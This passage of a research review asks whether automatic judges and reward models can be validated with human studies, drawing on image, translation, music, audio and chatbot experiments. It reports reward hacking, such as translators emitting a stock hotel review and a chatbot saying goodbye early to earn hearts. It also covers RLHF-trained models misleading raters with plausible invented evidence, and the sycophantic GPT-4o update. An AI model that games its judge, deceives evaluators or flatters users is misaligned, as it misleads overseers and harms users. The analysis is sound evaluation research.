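| CW-SSIM | 0.725 | Blurring, repeating patterns |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | Among the two best on three tasks |
| VIF | 0.654 | Exaggerated contrast |

A developer who trusted TID2013 would have chosen VSI and rejected LPIPS. MS-SSIM also predicts the ratings in such databases far better than MAE does, but the networks trained on it were not significantly better than those trained on MAE at any of the four tasks.

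Ding and colleagues explain many of the failures with another experiment, which needed no raters. They started from random noise or a heavily compressed photograph and adjusted the pixels to improve its score against the original. With a sound measure, this should recover the original. With many of the 17 measures they tried, the score improved substantially but the image ended up looking worse than at the start. These measures reduce an image to features that many images share, so a badly distorted image can have nearly the same features as the original. GMSD's flaw is especially clear, because it measures how much the error varies across the image and so gives a perfect score to a severe distortion that is equally bad everywhere.

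More realistic test data would have helped only partly. The researchers also tested 13 measures on nine databases of images produced by real processing methods. DISTS had the highest correlation with human ratings on eight of them, so testing on these databases would have identified one of the two best measures. It would have been less helpful for identifying the other, LPIPS. On one deblurring database, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.867, below GMSD's 0.918, although the deblurring network trained on GMSD produced severe ripples.

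The same four researchers had developed DISTS, which is a reason for caution. However, the raters did not know the purpose of the study, and LPIPS, which other people developed, did about as well except at enlarging images. The researchers trained only one network for each measure and task, but LPIPS and DISTS led on three separate tasks, so luck in a single training run can't explain their success.

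### A translation that fits any sentence

In machine translation, the measures are often neural networks trained to predict human ratings. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined six measures by training translation models on them in six language directions. For each sentence, a model produced 12 candidate translations, the measure scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

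When the researchers trained an English-to-German model on BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its score on BLEU, which counts matching words, fell to zero. The model had learned to respond to unrelated sentences with German praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions of this text made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

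Yan and colleagues traced the text to the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT rewarded them. The researchers suspect that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came partly from similar collections. Another measure, BARTScore, had a similar flaw, and a German-to-English model trained on it repeated the word "Mallorca" over and over.

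Training on BLEURT did not cause a collapse in every language. For translation into English, it also raised scores on two other neural measures, COMET and UniTE. A developer who had tested BLEURT only on translation into English would have had no warning of the collapse in German. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore, which depends more on individual words, eliminated the repeated translations.

No people rated these translations. Raters weren't needed to reject a hotel review as a translation of an unrelated sentence, but they would be needed to choose between measures that did not cause such an obvious failure. The researchers also note that their method can't find a flaw that all the measures share, because they detected each problem by a fall in the other measures' scores.

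### Scoring a generator with the measure that trained it

Using the same measure, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it is a problem that translation researchers call metric interference. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal (2025) found that it strongly distorts the scores of individual translations, even when the system is optimized with one measure and evaluated with another. Switching measures for the final evaluation is therefore not always enough.

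The earlier example of a noisy judge shows why. The judge chose the best of 16 answers and gave its choices an average score of 2.50, although their true quality was only 1.25. Suppose a second measure, just as noisy, evaluates those choices. If the correlation between the two measures' errors is r, then

average score from the second measure = 1.25 × (1 + r)

The second measure gives the correct average of 1.25 when its errors are unrelated to the judge's, but 1.87 when the two sets of errors are correlated at r = 0.5. It would therefore show a large difference between two equally accurate judges if only one of them made errors correlated with its own.

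Different measures often make related errors because many start from the same pretrained model. Yan and colleagues found especially strong correlations between BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT, and between COMET and UniTE, which both use XLM-RoBERTa. In image generation, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that popular judges of beauty, human preference and agreement with the prompt all overlook distorted structures. An evaluation with any of these judges could miss these distortions, even if a different one was used to train the generator.

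*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) adds that the same score can correspond to different human ratings for different translation systems. A measure can correlate well with human ratings overall and still favour one system, so researchers comparing systems need to check whether it treats those systems equally. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took sensible precautions by using one measure to choose translations, five others to evaluate them, and human ratings for English to Japanese.

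Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compare automatic and human evaluations directly in *T2A-Feedback*. They fine-tuned a model that generates sound from text, using two sets of preference data. CLAP, an existing measure of how well a clip matches a description, ranked the clips in one set. Three new scorers ranked the other, checking whether every described event occurs, whether the events are in the right order and how good the audio sounds. The table gives win rates over the original model on 100 long prompts after DPO training, according to the three scorers and to two human annotators.

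| Question | CLAP data: scorers | CLAP data: people | New data: scorers | New data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the events present? | 55% | 65% | 58% | 68% |
| Are they in the right order? | 52% | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Does the audio sound good? | 49% | 59% | 52% | 68% |

On the order of events, the scorer gave the new data a 12-point lead, but people put it 2 points behind. We would expect this gap if the scorer favoured a generator trained on its own rankings. On sound quality, however, the scorer gave the new data a lead of only 3 points, while people gave it 9, so the automatic scores were not consistently biased. With only two annotators and 100 prompts, even the 9-point lead could be due to chance. The two datasets also contain clips from different generators, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the judge.

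Wang and colleagues describe the improvements from the CLAP data on these prompts as marginal, which matches their automatic scores but not the human win rates of 59% to 65%.

### Music and the listeners who rate it

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) compared automatic rewards with human preferences as ways to improve MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a text description. The automatic reward combined estimates of how well a clip matches the text and of its recording quality. The second reward came from a model trained on 300,000 choices by users of a public demonstration, who heard two clips and could award a trophy to their favourite. The researchers trained one generator with each reward, and a third with the automatic reward followed by the users' reward model.

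Experienced listeners rated pairs of clips from 1 to 5 for 101 prompts. Three people rated each pair, giving 303 ratings for each comparison.

| Reward | Win rate over original model, ties dropped | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 3.07 |
| Automatic | 83% | 3.54 |
| User preferences | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic, then user preferences | 87% | 3.82 |

The combined version also beat the automatic version 66% of the time and the user-preference version 62%. Counting ties as half-wins would lower the automatic reward's 83% to 76%.

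Raters found the generators trained on the reward model comparable to those trained on the estimates of recording quality and text match, although the reward model had higher static accuracy. It picked the clip that users preferred in 60% of held-out pairs, while the estimate of recording quality did so in 53.3% and the estimate of text match in 51.6%, barely better than guessing.

One reason may be that raters had instructions to consider text match and recording quality as well as overall appeal, while users had no instructions. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that users and raters may want different things, and that they did not measure whether users noticed an improvement. Another possible reason is that both clips in each user comparison came from the same model, so their recording quality may have differed too little to decide many votes. Training can change recording quality much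 more. With the automatic reward, it raised the estimated quality from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5.

The reward model's 60% agreement with users is also better than it looks, because members of the research team who listened to 156 of the pairs agreed with the users only 60% of the time too. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), an overview of the field, cites the results as evidence that current metrics are inadequate. The metrics clearly don't capture all of musical taste, but training on two of them still produced a large improvement in these raters' judgment.

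The advantage of combining the rewards is less certain. The researchers chose checkpoints by looking at the automatic scores and listening to the music. The model trained on the automatic reward had 10,000 steps of training, the one trained on user preferences had 2,000, and the one trained on the combination had 11,000 in total. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of adding the second judge from the effect of training longer and in two stages.

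### What carries over to language models

Image generators are closer to chat models, because many different images can satisfy one prompt. *MJ-Bench* (2024) used almost the same design as Frick and colleagues. It fine-tuned an image generator separately with feedback from each of six judges and had people evaluate the six results. Frick and colleagues tested nine judges, so with only six, *MJ-Bench* can identify a good judge more easily than it can validate a benchmark.

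Reward hacking also occurs with judges trained on human votes on images. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes a preference model that sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so the researchers stopped training early. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the researchers trained a judge on about 5 million pairs of votes and still added a separate penalty for reward hacking.

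Teams that work on language models could adopt the check that Ding and colleagues ran before their human study. Each judge scores all the generators, and it should normally rank the one trained with it first. If it does not, the training run may have failed, and human votes on that generator would be weak evidence about the judge. The check takes almost no extra work once the generators exist.

The image-processing results may exaggerate how quickly a language model would exploit its judge. Ding and colleagues could calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score and use the result to train the network directly. In reinforcement learning, a language model usually gets only a score for a finished answer, so it has to find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. On the other hand, most measures in captioning, translation and image processing compare the output with a correct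 example. A judge of open-ended answers often has no such example, and the hotel reviews show that a judge can be fooled even when it has one.

Votes on single outputs can also miss a loss of variety. *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that one common way to train image generators on a reward made their images much less diverse. Its 20 participants cast 4,800 votes, with separate questions on diversity, image quality and agreement with the text. A language model that gives everyone the same story could also win many individual comparisons, so a human study of creative writing should show raters several answers to each prompt.

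The greatest difference is how easily people can assess the outputs. A rater can compare a caption with its photograph in seconds, and most listeners know at once whether they like a piece of music. But a long answer about tax law may contain an error that takes an hour to find, and a rater who votes on a general impression can easily miss it.

Translation researchers have a method that would help with such answers. They pay professionals to mark each error and its severity instead of asking for an overall preference. For *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), which evaluated translations selected with neural measures, nine professional translators marked the errors. Each major error counted for 5 penalty points, each minor one for 1, and minor punctuation errors for 0.1. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), the same rater marked all 11 to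 15 translations of a passage, so that a strict rater would be equally strict with every system. The study covered 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Lawyers or doctors could mark the answers of competing generators in the same way, though they would need time to check each claim.

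## When people approve of a worse model

In a human study of judges, the generator that raters prefer counts as the better one. This can be wrong if raters can't see an answer's flaws, or if they like answers that serve them badly. The danger is greatest when the judge was trained on people's choices, because it may make the same errors as the raters. The generator trained with that judge can then exploit those errors, and the study's results will wrongly favor the judge.

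### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this failure in two tasks with known answers. In the reading comprehension task, a generator chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

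The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter generators with PPO. For reading comprehension, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They modeled this rule on the raters, who in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

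Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the generator before or after training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
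|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the generator got wrong both before and after training, so it shows directly that wrong outputs became more convincing. In the second row, the raters did worse than chance after training.

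The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain these results. The outputs had changed. Arguments for wrong answers had fewer internal contradictions and more plausible invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that raters thought of. One failed nearly three quarters of the official tests but passed every test its rater wrote. In the earlier simulation, researchers discovered that the generators had deceived a model judge by reading the outputs, but the people reading the outputs here still missed the errors.

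A little arithmetic shows how this can reverse a comparison of judges:

approval = correctness × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − correctness) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose raters accept 80% of the right answers from each of two generators, A and B. They accept 40% of A's wrong answers but 60% of B's, because B is more persuasive. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, A's approval rate is 64% and B's is 70%. The study would pick B, the worse generator, and collecting more votes would not correct the error.

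Wen and colleagues came close to demonstrating such a reversal. In an additional experiment, they rewarded generators for correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, but on the 160 questions that people rated, approval rose only slightly or fell. A team that compared the rewards by how much they raised approval would have preferred the flawed ones. In the reading task, though, the raters' reluctance to approve was reasonable, because a correct answer with a poor explanation is of limited use to someone who has to decide whether to believe it. Training had rewarded the right choice but not the argument for it, so the arguments were often unconvincing and many raters answered that they were unsure.

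### A dispute about the training

Later work has cast doubt on how well this early result represents ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and the generator received only its opening. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The generator could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

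They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer generator, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy but can't fully explain the reward hacking.

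Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that many training systems cut long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The imitation is imperfect because their raters, unlike the reward model, could look up a quotation, even though they couldn't have read 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

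The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly this experiment shows that ordinary training leads models to do so. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Even so, the raters approved of more answers from a generator that was no more accurate than before, so a human study can go wrong in this way. It is not yet known how often this would happen after well-designed training.

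### Confident answers get the benefit of the doubt

Tone can sway raters even when the generator wasn't trained to persuade. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers underreported errors overall, and more so in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the unsure answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the unsure ones.

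The researchers do not claim that their own labels are unbiased, but these results suggest that people are more likely to miss errors in a confident answer and to suspect them in a hesitant one. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, which is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more confident.

In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and a different group scored overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. This kind of check finds careless raters but misses attentive ones who trust a confident tone.

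Length and a chatty style may have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. People still chose the human answers more often, so style did not override their judgment.

The regression described earlier can adjust for length and headings because a computer can count them. Confidence is harder to measure, and adjusting for it would wrongly penalize a generator whose answers sound confident because they are correct.

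### An update that passed its user tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, such as improving ChatGPT's use of its memory of past conversations. It believes these changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

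Automatic evaluations of the new model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how users behave with the new version and the old one. The small group given the new version seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

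OpenAI published no figures for how much users liked the update or how much more sycophantic it was. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI says only that the ratings probably made it worse. The testers' warning may also seem clearer in hindsight than it was. Some testers were concerned about tone and style but did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

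The episode is still a real case of a model that did well in automatic tests and with users but that its developer soon judged unfit. It also differs from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because users did not have to be mistaken about any fact to approve of the model. Someone may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant, and ten more minutes with the answer would not necessarily change that. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

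### What users do when a judge learns from them

Two companies have published A/B tests of judges trained on users' behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a message a heart, called a Love reaction. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to attract hearts. The correlation between the reward model's average score for each version and the change in that version's rate of Love reactions was 0.95.

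It was an excellent judge by that check. The researchers then trained three generators that differed only in the weight on the Love reward, which they added to rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each generator answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Result | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
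| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

Users clearly gave more hearts to the generator with the highest weight. The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is less certain. The researchers treated all prompts as independent, although one person can send many. If correlation between one person's prompts raised the true variance by only 17%, the gain would no longer be statistically significant.

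The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both generators trained with the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The generator learned from this to say goodbye before the conversation was over. Answer length hardly changed, so adjusting for it would not have revealed any of these changes.

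Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their results show that scores for both fell. Those scores come from reward models, so the fall does not prove that users found the answers less helpful. The A/B test counted hearts and did not measure whether people got what they needed.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, measured user behavior over a longer period. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) left the generator unchanged and compared three judges using best-of-n with n = 4. The first judge predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the change over 30 days compared with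 using no judge.

| What the judge predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Of the three judges, the one that lengthened conversations most had done the least to bring people back after 30 days. A team that measured only conversation length would have ranked it first. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, since it is about twice the combined margin of error, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% is within that margin.

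Users' behaviour also depends on things other than answer quality. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a slower generator could lose such a test even if its replies were better. User ratings did not help much either, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the extra use was good for people. Someone might return because the app is entertaining or because they feel unable to stop, and the retention figure would be the same. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, acknowledges that retention may not match what developers care about, but then turns to time spent in the app, which has the same problem.

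### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to include questions with known answers. In the invented example, where A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, about 385 questions for each generator would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, without any human votes. But known answers exist for only some tasks, and someone has to establish them. For the reading task, three to five people had to judge each question with no time limit. Known answers also don't show whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind, so they can supplement the human study but not replace it.

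Giving raters more time would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Suppose that with more time they accept only half as many wrong answers from each generator in the example. A's approval is then 56% and B's is 55%. The right generator is ahead, but detecting such a small lead would take nearly 39,000 ratings of each. Longer ratings also add many hours of work. Collecting 780 votes takes 130 hours at ten minutes per vote, and would take 780 hours at an hour per vote.

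Tools have to address the errors that raters miss. The students who judged programs could run them, yet they still accepted nearly half of the trained generator's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues suggest having language models help raters by writing tests, criticising answers or debating each other, but they note that few studies of such help had tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A model assistant might also miss the same errors as the judge under test. One fully automatic method, which looked for signs of a wrong program in the generator's internal activity, did little better than chance. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

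Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected group of trained and well-paid raters. This should reduce errors, but the raters who were misled had already been selected. Wen and colleagues kept 35 of the 45 readers and 10 of the 20 programmers they hired. People with deeper expertise might do better, but they would cost more. They may also want different things from an answer than ordinary users do, which is why Han and colleagues prefer to learn from users.

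Asking raters separately whether an answer is correct and whether they like it takes little effort, but people find it hard to keep the two apart. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong prompt, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. Different crowdworkers scored overall quality, so giving the two questions to different people does not fully solve the problem, and it requires more raters.

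Delayed outcomes can reveal effects that a single vote misses, but the tests at Chai took 30 days and required groups of at least 10,000 new users, which few research teams have. If one of the models is harmful, thousands of people use it for a month before anyone knows. A delayed measure is also only useful if it reflects some benefit to the user. For a tutoring system, a later exam would be more informative than the number of students who keep using it.

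OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests can catch a repeat of that fault, but the next fault may be different. Giving testers' doubts more weight could catch unfamiliar faults, but it would also delay some updates that were fine.

### When being liked is the aim

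Rater approval can still be a good measure when there is no hidden correct answer for raters to miss, as with a short story, a birthday poem or a choice between two friendly tones. If readers enjoy one story more, it has succeeded as a story, and an expert who prefers the other has different taste. Irvine and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot made for entertainment should aim to be engaging. On this view, the cheerful tone at Meta was an improvement for people who wanted company, and a lower helpfulness score may matter little in role-play.

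The reply works as long as raters would keep their preference after learning more about the answer. Readers have no reason to like a story less because its events are invented, but they probably would change their vote if they learned that the evidence in an argument was invented, and they might if they learned that a chatbot praises every business plan. Many requests call for some qualities that people can judge as they read and others that they can judge only with more information. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to a relative wants a warm tone, which they can judge for themselves, and sensible advice, which they may be able to judge only after the relative replies.

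Even when the only goal is for people to like the generator, raters should use it for about as long as its intended audience will, because a joke that wins a rater's vote in one conversation can become tiresome by the tenth.

A win for judge A in a blind human study is therefore evidence only that these raters, with the time, tools and question they were given, preferred the outputs of the generator trained with judge A. For fiction, that may be all a developer needs to know. For medical advice or computer code, a developer also needs evidence that the raters could have recognised a worse answer before concluding that judge A trained the better generator. The same caution applies to a loss, since judge A may have taught its generator to give correct answers that raters found unconvincing.
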